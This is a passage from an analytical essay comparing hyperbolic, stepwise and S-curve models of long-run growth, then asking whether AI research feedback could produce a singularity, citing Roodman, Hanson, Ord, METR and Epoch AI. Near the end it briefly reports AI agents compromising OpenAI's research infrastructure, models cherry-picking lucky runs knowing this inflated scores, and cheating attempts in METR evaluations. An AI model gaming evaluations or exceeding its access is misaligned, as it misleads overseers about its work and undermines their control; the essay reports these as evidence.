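where Y is output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. With B = 0 growth is exponential, and any B above zero can produce a singularity. The shocks feed back into later growth. An epidemic shrinks the economy, a smaller economy grows more slowly, and so one bad century can delay everything that follows.

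The preferred fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 1.46, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. Most historical figures fall near the middle of the range the fitted equation predicts for them. Starting from output in 2019, the equation gives a 50% chance that output reaches infinity by 2047. Fits to other versions of the data give median dates between 2041 and 2060.

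Roodman's singularity date hardly depends on the ancient figures. He cut the oldest ones to about a third, then raised them almost threefold, with smaller changes to later ones, and the date moved by three or four years. Recent figures matter far more. When he stopped the series in 2000, the date was 2031, which was 31 years away. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047, still 28 years away.

The reason is that growth has been too slow. On the smooth part of the curve, the time left equals 1/(B × growth rate), so 28 years corresponds to growth of about 6.5% a year. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or 3.7% growth a year.

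Roodman checked whether such misses look like random shocks, and they don't. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 lie progressively higher in their predicted ranges, and from 1960 each figure lies lower in its range than the one before. This pattern suggests that the equation leaves out something systematic, such as the industrial revolution as a distinct event and the fall in birth rates. Fitted to population alone, the equation gives a median date of 2175.

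The data before 10,000 BC cause another problem. When Roodman started from 1 million BC, the fitted equation gave a 98% chance that the human economy would never take off, and it took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, since otherwise nobody would be around to fit the curve, or that the model is substantially incomplete. The second explanation seems more likely to me, because the model has to use the same constants for the time before and after language.

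Roodman still takes the hyperbola seriously because economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. In the standard model, output grows steadily only if the economist assumes that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. If every input depends on output, the economy explodes or collapses. In one of his simulations, output soars, uses up natural resources and then falls to zero.

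### Hunting, farming, industry

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a series of steps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which treats the economy as a mixture of "modes", each growing at its own constant rate. A new mode starts tiny, grows much faster than the rest of the economy, and eventually outweighs it. World growth then speeds up even though no single mode accelerates.

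Hanson fitted this idea to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC, mostly from the economic historian Brad DeLong. To combine an old mode x with a new one y, he used

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is large, the economy follows whichever mode is bigger, and the change is abrupt. If a is close to zero, the two modes blend slowly. The table gives the May 2000 version of his results, with an earlier phase of animal brain growth for comparison.

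| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

The switch to farming was sharp (a = 2.4), as expected when farmers and hunters compete for the same land. The switch to industry was very gradual (a = 0.09), which is why output still doubled only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He found that the step model had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But the step model has more adjustable constants, so it would be expected to fit better.

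If the next speed-up is like the earlier ones, the new mode will double the economy every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The timing is much less certain. Two of the dates Hanson estimated, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he made the estimates, and others range from 2067 to 2120. In his illustration, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before.

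Hanson checked the models by refitting them to data ending in 1900. A simple sum of four exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The blended version forecast a 22-fold rise.

Hanson's forecast can now be checked against growth since 2000. His formula gives a growth rate halfway between those of two modes at the point where the modes are equal, so growth in 2020 should have been about 5.5% a year. Output should have multiplied by about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Part of the gap comes from DeLong's figures, which include an allowance for better and more varied goods. Without that allowance, the forecast is still about 2.4. Hanson's industry mode has therefore predicted too much growth, as has Roodman's hyperbola.

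The evidence for the early steps is also thin. The doubling time for hunting comes almost entirely from two population estimates, about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error in the second estimate. The area and density behind it multiply to 9.65 million people. The older estimates that Hanson rejected give a similar doubling time of about 200,000 years, but they are not reliable either.

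A series of steps can also lead to a singularity. If each mode runs about a hundred times faster than the last and ends after a similar amount of growth, the modes get shorter by a roughly constant factor and the series converges on a finite date. Hanson projected only one more mode because he expected physical limits to intervene soon afterwards. Without limits, the steps would form a spiral with an acceleration ratio of over a hundred instead of two or three.

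### Can the ancient data tell steps from a curve?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, tested the claim that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He concluded that almost nothing supports it. Growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but a single jump explains that at least as well as a long-standing trend.

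Garfinkel's main complaint is about the sources. As far as he could find, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Archaeologists also estimate population from the number of radiocarbon dates they obtain for each period, and those series show bursts of growth at different times in different regions. Garfinkel thought these series were weak evidence against a hyperbola.

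Early population estimates are too uncertain to show whether growth accelerated. Kremer's sources give about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years after it, which looks like acceleration. But if the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed. In the database Roodman used for his margins of error, the AD 1 figure is uncertain by 75% either way.

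Replying to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but didn't think this favoured steps. He reckoned that dropping them removes about a third of the relevant evidence. The rest shows acceleration over the very long run and since 1500, where the data are best, and three clean exponentials fit the period since 1500 badly. He added that people believe in separate agricultural and industrial revolutions largely because of the same sort of historical guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts. Christiano does see a good reason for one step, the shift to farming. Food that people grow can increase steadily from almost nothing while food that they find stays level, so total growth jumps once farming overtakes foraging.

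Roodman replied in the same discussion that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Growth exactly proportional to size means B = 1, but a singularity needs only B above zero, and Roodman's own estimate of B is about half of Kremer's. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman agreed that growth may come in episodes, and that the episodes may be over. His remaining objection to the step model is that nobody has written a simple equation that generates steps, whereas a one-line equation generates a hyperbola.

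Garfinkel's argument makes it hard to claim that growth has followed a hyperbolic law for the last 12,000 years, but it doesn't establish Hanson's steps. Of the alternatives to a hyperbola, he thinks the most likely is that growth in each pre-industrial era was irregular and stayed under some upper limit.

### Past the bend

An S-curve is easier to test, because the part that matters is recent. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double since the year 0, using DeLong's estimates without the allowance for better goods:

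| Doubling ended | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years it took | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

Until 1975, each doubling was on average 1.8 times as fast as the one before. If that trend had continued, the series would have converged around 1993. But the doubling after 1995 took more than 20 years.

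Korotayev dates the turn to about 1973, which fits this table and comes soon after the peak in population growth. He also interprets the singularity date in his milestone curves as the start of a long slowdown, but that date is 2027 or 2029, about half a century later. Both dates can be right only if growth in output and population slowed first and the rate of major innovations followed, and a milestone list with nothing after 1995 can't show whether it did.

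*Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes one precedent for a long slowdown, in which development in the universe decelerated for a few billion years after the Big Bang. That makes a general law of acceleration less plausible, though it doesn't show when acceleration on Earth should end.

There is good evidence for a bend in the 1970s, but on an S-curve growth would keep falling towards zero. World output has instead behaved more like an exponential. It took about 20 years to double from 1975 to 1995, and in Roodman's figures it doubled again between 2000 and 2019. Earlier pauses have also ended. The two 40-year doublings between 1860 and 1940 looked like a levelling-off, but the next doubling took half as long. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked, cites the European Enlightenment as an example of a burst of innovation that ended an earlier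 slowdown.

### Modis's forecasts against events

Theodore Modis's work is the best test case because he published dates for two rival shapes more than twenty years ago. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted two curves to the complexity that each milestone adds, which by his measure is the rate at which milestones occur. One curve is exponential, and the other follows the growth rate of an S-curve, rising to a peak and then falling symmetrically.

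The horizontal axis of both curves is the milestone's number, not its date, so his "exponential" is the spiral model. Each wait between milestones is 2.13 times shorter than the one before, and all the remaining milestones arrive before 2026. On the logistic curve, the waits are shortest around the present and then lengthen.

The logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. By the usual test, an improvement this large from one extra constant would be strong evidence. But Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, notes that the two curves describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point. That point is the 45 years between the transistor and DNA (about 1950) and the internet (1995), for which the exponential predicted about 28. The case for a bend therefore depended on one interval, and Modis had chosen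 the margin of error for the recent milestones arbitrarily because only one source covered them properly.

The same work restated the forecasts, counting from 1995 instead of 2000:

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis judged that none of the exponential fit's five milestones had appeared. Modis (2012) had already pointed out that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In 2025 there was one continuing change, in AI, rather than several separate leaps on the scale of the transistor or the internet, so a spiral with these dates is wrong.

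Modis dates the AI milestone to 2023, 28 years after the internet. The exponential fit had predicted a wait of 13 years and the logistic fit 38, so the logistic fit was closer but still 10 years off. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) gives the waits since the Renaissance as 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Modis forecast that the waits would lengthen, but on his list they have not yet done so.

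The forecasts have also changed, with one milestone's early arrival moving the date for the next from 2078 to 2050–2052. They also depend on which events the forecaster counts as milestones. Someone who thought the smartphone or gene editing as important as the printing press could use them to fill in several milestones that the exponential fit predicted but that seem to be missing. Someone less impressed by AI could say that the milestone the logistic fit predicted for 2033 is still to come.

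Modis's deeper reason for expecting an S-curve is an analogy with cream in coffee. The two are simple to describe when separate or fully mixed, and complicated only in between, so Modis infers that the complexity of society must also peak. But a cup left alone becomes uniform because nothing replenishes it, whereas the Earth receives energy from the sun every day. The analogy makes an eventual peak plausible but gives no reason to expect it now. When Modis fitted his curve to Richard Coren's list of 13 transitions, the midpoint came out at 1860 instead of 1990.

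### Curves inside curves

Smaller S-curves within the big curve, each starting as the last one flattens, would explain both the bends and the fresh accelerations. Modis drew seven of these through his original data, from the formation of the galaxy to modern science. Their midpoints lie 10.1 billion, 1.05 billion, 4 million, 308,000, 38,200, 6,130 and 225 years before the present. The ratio of each midpoint's age to the next varies from about 6 to about 260. Modis drew the curves by eye because he had only about four milestones for each.

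LePoire's version is more regular. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth* divides the past into three phases that began about 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago. Genes carried information in the first phase, brains in the second and writing in the third. Each phase contains about six smaller transitions, each roughly three times as fast as the last. Six steps of 3.16 make a factor of 1,000, which matches the spacing between the phases. On these figures, the writing phase should be finishing about now.

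It is less clear whether a new carrier of information will start a fourth phase or the whole sequence is the lower half of one large S-curve. LePoire notes that Modis's data allow the same two readings. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* considers a period after the curve bends, when devices may keep getting more intricate while slower change relieves the stress on people and organisations.

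Leonid Grinin, a Russian theorist of history who often works with Korotayev, links the curves to ways of making a living. He identifies three production revolutions: the agrarian, the industrial and the cybernetic, which began in the 1950s with automation and computing. Each starts with a burst of invention, then people spread and improve the new methods over a long period, and a second burst ends the revolution. The resulting system then matures and gives way to the next.

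| System of production | Dates | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 38,000–8000 BC | 30,000 |
| Crafts and farming | 8000 BC–AD 1430 | 9,400 |
| Trade and industry | 1430–1955 | 525 |
| Science and cybernetics | 1955 to 2090–2115 | 135–160 |

Grinin expects the second burst of the cybernetic revolution, led by medicine, between the 2030s and the 2070s. He, Anton Grinin and Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the pace of successive phases and got a singularity around 2106, which they interpret as a shift to slower development.

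The lengths in the table shrink by factors of about 3, 18 and 3 to 4, so the acceleration is clear but uneven. The date of 2106 is hardly an independent result, because it falls inside the range that the scheme already gave for the end of its last period. The scheme does offer dated expectations, though. If the 2030s pass without a wave of new medical and self-regulating technology, Grinin's timing is wrong.

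### More researchers for the same progress

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto found exponential growth in the patent record. This evidence favours neither the hyperbola nor the steps. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, though, because changes in law and company strategy also affect how many people apply for.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in a 2017 essay that science advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists and the amount of equipment they use have grown exponentially. He reasoned that discoveries get harder and that larger groups spend more of their time coordinating. He expected the same problems to slow any AI that tried to improve itself.

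The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher therefore halved roughly every ten years. The economists found the same pattern in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

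This explains how growth can stay exponential for a long time. It also means that growth should slow once the number of researchers stops rising, which would give an S-curve. The research workforce can't grow faster than the population forever.

Roodman disagrees that falling research productivity rules out a hyperbola. Suppose that twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce twice the output. If technology improves as well, output more than doubles, and the surplus can pay for more researchers. Growth can then accelerate even while each researcher achieves less. The argument is sound if extra output leads to more researchers. It did when more food led to a larger population. Since birth rates fell, it has done so only as far as countries move people into research.

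Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this point to explain why world growth accelerated over 10,000 years, while income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Growth accelerated because labour, capital and technology could all build up together, and it became steady because population stopped rising in response to output. On this account, the same process produces hyperbolic growth when higher output leads to more people and steady exponential growth when it doesn't. Machines that could do researchers' work would restore this feedback, since a richer economy can build more machines.

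### What each shape rules out

The four shapes allow some of the same things but rule out different ones. The growth rates for Roodman's curve follow from B = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047.

| Shape | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Hyperbola (Roodman) | Decades of steady growth. The smooth path needs about 11% a year in 2030 and 15% in 2035. |
| Steps (Hanson) | A gradual speed-up over several decades, or no new mode by about 2120 |
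| S-curve (Modis, Korotayev) | World output doubling in under 15 years, or a leap comparable to AI well before 2050 |
| Nested S-curves (LePoire, Grinin) | Almost nothing, unless the author fixes the dates and sizes of the smaller curves beforehand |

The evidence counts most against Roodman's hyperbola. The shocks in his model can explain a few slow years, but growth has fallen short of the predicted path since 1960. A hyperbola with a later singularity date would still be tenable, as long as its supporters don't postpone the date every time growth falls short.

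Hanson's step model is the hardest to refute soon, because it predicts ordinary growth until the jump. The jump would be unmistakable, since *Testing My Growth Model* describes a change, within about five years, to an economy that doubles every month or faster. If output instead doubled in ten years, then in seven, then in five, the step model and the S-curve would both be wrong, and some version of the hyperbola would be right.

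## Is the interval between advances still shrinking? The case of artificial intelligence

The doubling times of world population and world output stopped shrinking about half a century ago. In a spiral model, the intervals keep shrinking towards zero, so anyone who still expects that pattern has to explain why the shrinking would resume. The usual explanation today is AI that does research, including research on AI.

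### Good's argument

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines were better than people at designing machines. Whether it would depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how long each takes to build. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. If instead each machine is twice as good as the last but always takes two years to build, the result is ordinary exponential growth with a two-year doubling time.

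Economists became interested in AI because it might restore the feedback between people and ideas that broke when birth rates fell. A human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and train, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained AI model as it has chips for.

### Which returns to research give a singularity

The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the standard equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026. They start from Charles Jones's equation for ideas:

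dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour. When economists apply the equation to AI, A is computational efficiency, the useful work an AI gets out of a given amount of computing. λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is above zero, so a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth.

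Now let AI do the research. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by A. Putting L = C·A into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, A reaches infinity at a finite date when the exponent is above 1, that is, when λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, each time research labour doubles. When the ratio is above 1, each doubling of efficiency leads to more than one further doubling.

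The table starts all three cases at the same speed, fast enough to double A in a year if the growth rate stayed put.

| λ | β | Exponent | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 11 months | 2.3 months | After 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 13 months | 62 months | None |

In the top row, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one after it, so the doublings form a spiral, though the intervals shrink by a much smaller factor than in Panov's.

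In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself, let alone run away. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

The equation also leaves out gains in intelligence. A is efficiency, so only the amount of AI labour explodes. Ord regards this as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself cleverer. But more labour of the same quality may not be enough for that. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord doubts that unlimited computing would produce the same gains on tasks where it can't.

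### Faster than exponential, with no vertical limit

In equations of this type there is nothing between exponential growth and a singularity, because the exponent is either 1 or above it. Ord points out that the gap comes from the choice of equation. Take

dA/dt = A·log A

The growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date. Starting from 10, a plain exponential (dA/dt = A) reaches 27 after one unit of time and 201 after three. With dA/dt = A·log A, A reaches 523 after one unit and about 10^20 after three. With dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after a tenth of a unit.

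Ord suggests this might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits a little from what the others find, so that each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of their number. He concedes that the zone is narrow, since a little duplication of effort would push growth out of it.

### The time round the loop

In smooth equations, an improvement feeds back at once, but in AI research this can take months or years, because somebody has to turn each improvement into a new system before that system can help with the next. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker has a similar delay. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each burst of sound has to cross the room before the microphone can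 pick it up again.

A singularity is impossible if the generation time is fixed, for the same reason that the milestone model of Bellina and colleagues stays finite when it runs in equal steps. The rule dA/dt = A² gives hyperbolic growth in continuous time but only doubly exponential growth in equal steps.

Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner had to cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances. Capability must also grow without bound over the infinite series of rounds. A spiral with any constant ratio above 1 meets the Zeno condition, but generation times can shrink toward zero without meeting it. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the first million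 take 14.4 years and the total has no limit.

The size of each improvement matters little to the classification, as one of Ord's examples shows. Suppose round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The rounds then add up to about 100.6 years, and A is infinite at the end. But a year before that date, after about 10^200 rounds, A has risen by only 461. A system could therefore be heading for a mathematical singularity and still seem to progress slowly for a century.

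Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave the standard toy model of shrinking intervals in 1985. If AIs that do research double the speed of the computers they run on, the next doubling takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the whole infinite series takes four. The table compares this rule, starting with a 12-month round, with a loop whose rounds can't get shorter than one month. In both cases, every round doubles capability.

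| Round | Capability | Halving loop: length in months | Month it ends | Loop with a floor: length in months | Month it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.75 | 23.25 | 1 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.38 | 23.63 | 1 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.02 | 23.98 | 1 | 28.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about a minute | just under 24 | 1 | 38.5 |

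The two histories are identical for 22 and a half months. Without a floor on the interval between advances, capability then goes to infinity within six weeks. With a floor, it grows exponentially, multiplying by 4,096 every year. If the interval is plotted as a radius, the history with a floor spirals inward until it reaches the minimum interval, then continues as a circle.

Ord thinks there is very likely a limit to how short the loop can get. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades to develop, and a better way of training a large model takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but that is a small part of the job and its gains would soon run out. He therefore expects growth to start as an exponential at human speed, then run faster than exponentially while AI takes over the work and the loop shortens. Once the loop can't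 get any shorter, growth would settle into a much steeper exponential, and finally flatten into an S-curve as capability nears some ceiling. A shortage of training data or the limits of silicon chips might set that ceiling, which could be well below the highest possible intelligence.

Rising growth rates over a limited period can't show whether growth is hyperbolic. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after can look like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the result is e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Settling the question requires measuring the feedback loop itself, and Ord proposes that governments make AI companies report their generation times. Almost all published measures instead track the level of capability that models have reached.

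### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most widely used measure of AI capability level is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI keeps an internal version. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI finds that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. At the faster rate, a 14-point gain would take about 10 months instead of 12. That would be a mild speed-up, but there may be none, because the two estimates use different starting dates and different versions of the index.

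Epoch AI builds indices on which each extra point multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor, so a straight line on such an index represents exponential growth in those odds. Ord draws a parallel with chess, where computers' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether progress counts as faster than exponential can therefore depend on the scale, but the scale mostly doesn't affect whether progress is singular, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date.

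Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fits eight curves, one of them a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, to four measures of capability. It fits each curve to the early data only, checks how well the curve predicts the next six months, and repeats this as the data lengthens. On three measures the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. That is a change of speed with steady growth on either side, more like one of Hanson's steps than a spiral. The evidence for the exact shape is weak, though, since several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

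Evidence from inside Anthropic is stronger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, its main finding was that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes this as the company making as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

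That makes two equal gains, one in 24 months and one in 12. If the halving continued, the next gains would take six months, three months and so on, and the series would converge in October 2027. METR's wider range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, would put that date between April 2027 and early 2030. But this projection rests on a single ratio, which a straight line that once became twice as steep would also produce. On the spiral, the next gain of the same size arrives by April 2027 and another by July, while on the steeper straight line the next one takes until October.

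Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models alone could reflect a single step up, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He argues that METR's scores for three unreleased models rule this out. Those scores do make a single step less likely, but they cover only a few months.

METR's explanation matters as much as its estimate, because a spiral model requires feedback. METR ruled out a faster build-up of training compute as the cause of the speed-up and judged that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't check this figure because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence that METR found convincing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto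 freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw nothing that would hold progress back over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Other measures of level

OpenAI has published a quite different measure, called perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, so lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, an OpenAI model began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a leap.

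A plateau followed by a leap fits stacked S-curves better than one smooth hyperbola. OpenAI credits the leap mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Ord suspects that the shape comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. In any case, log-perplexity can't improve without limit, because some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, which keeps the measure above zero.

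The opposite problem affects METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Ord compares it with the average time between a machine's failures. A finite improvement in reliability, to 100%, makes that average infinite. The time horizon may already be near the end of its useful range. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR did not endorse any of the three figures.

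Revenue has a clearer scale, and its growth has sped up every year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The doubling time fell by about a quarter each time, from about 7.2 months to 5.4 and then 4.0. This could have happened without feedback, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's own growth did. World output accelerates in the same way in Hanson's model.

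The broadest measure of technological level is output per hour worked in the United States. It has grown by about 2% a year on average since the 1940s, and the annual average for every decade has been between 1% and 3%. Annual growth since the release of ChatGPT has stayed within that range. So far, output per hour has grown at a steady exponential rate, doubling about every 35 years. It responds slowly to new technology because firms take years to reorganise around it, so it would probably not show the first rounds of an acceleration inside a few AI companies.

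### What agents do in the laboratory

OpenAI's own researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

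The odds of success nearly tripled for the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold for the longer ones. The success rate is also a level, and it can't exceed 100%, so its curve will end up S-shaped whatever happens to AI research as a whole. Two dates can't show whether the curve is still in its exponential phase. Some of the gain may also come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, since success ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

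There are other reasons to be cautious about the rise. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a stricter standard, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, and finds that it grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolated benchmark trends predicted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave some of its own staff's work to six models, including the two that lead its index, and none reached the standard it expects of an employee.

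Companies also publish figures on how busy the agents are. In the September edition, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent working days for every human one in its research organisation. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did on average in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, though some METR colleagues disagree. Anthropic employees put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR estimates that the company is progressing at about twice the old rate.

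One would expect such a gap if the slowest steps set the pace. Suppose a round of research takes 12 months, with nine spent on coding and analysis and three spent waiting for training runs. If AI cut the nine months to nothing, the round would still take three months, however many agents were at work. OpenAI similarly warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its own figures and that computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles fall.

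### How long is the loop now?

No company publishes a generation time. The closest thing is in METR's account of Anthropic, where three unreleased models finished training in July, in August–September and in September–October. These gaps of a month or two don't give the generation time, just as the spacing of births in a family doesn't give the age of the parents. Training and preparation take months, so the projects must have overlapped, and a model finished in August can have had little part in designing one finished in October.

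Some parts of the loop have become shorter. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers can test an experimental tool in a day instead of several. Other parts can get longer. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. If more capable models need more checking, safety work will set a minimum length for the loop, and that minimum may increase.

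A loop as short as the spiral requires would also have to run without people, and in October Epoch AI tested whether one round of it can. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each given 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a training method. Their results were compared with those of a recently published human method, which neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated near-identical runs and picked the luckiest results, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores.

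Two newer models still fell short of the published method, even though their training data probably included it. So carrying out an idea is an obstacle, as well as coming up with one. The test covers a single method and doesn't measure how long a round takes, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly. But it bears more directly on the loop than any benchmark score. It shows that in the autumn of 2026 people still had to take part in every round, which fits human-led exponential growth with AI assistance but not yet a spiral.

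OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. People came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although some staff who work on the first stage of training developed ideas with an agent, and one said it had made important suggestions. Another said he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.
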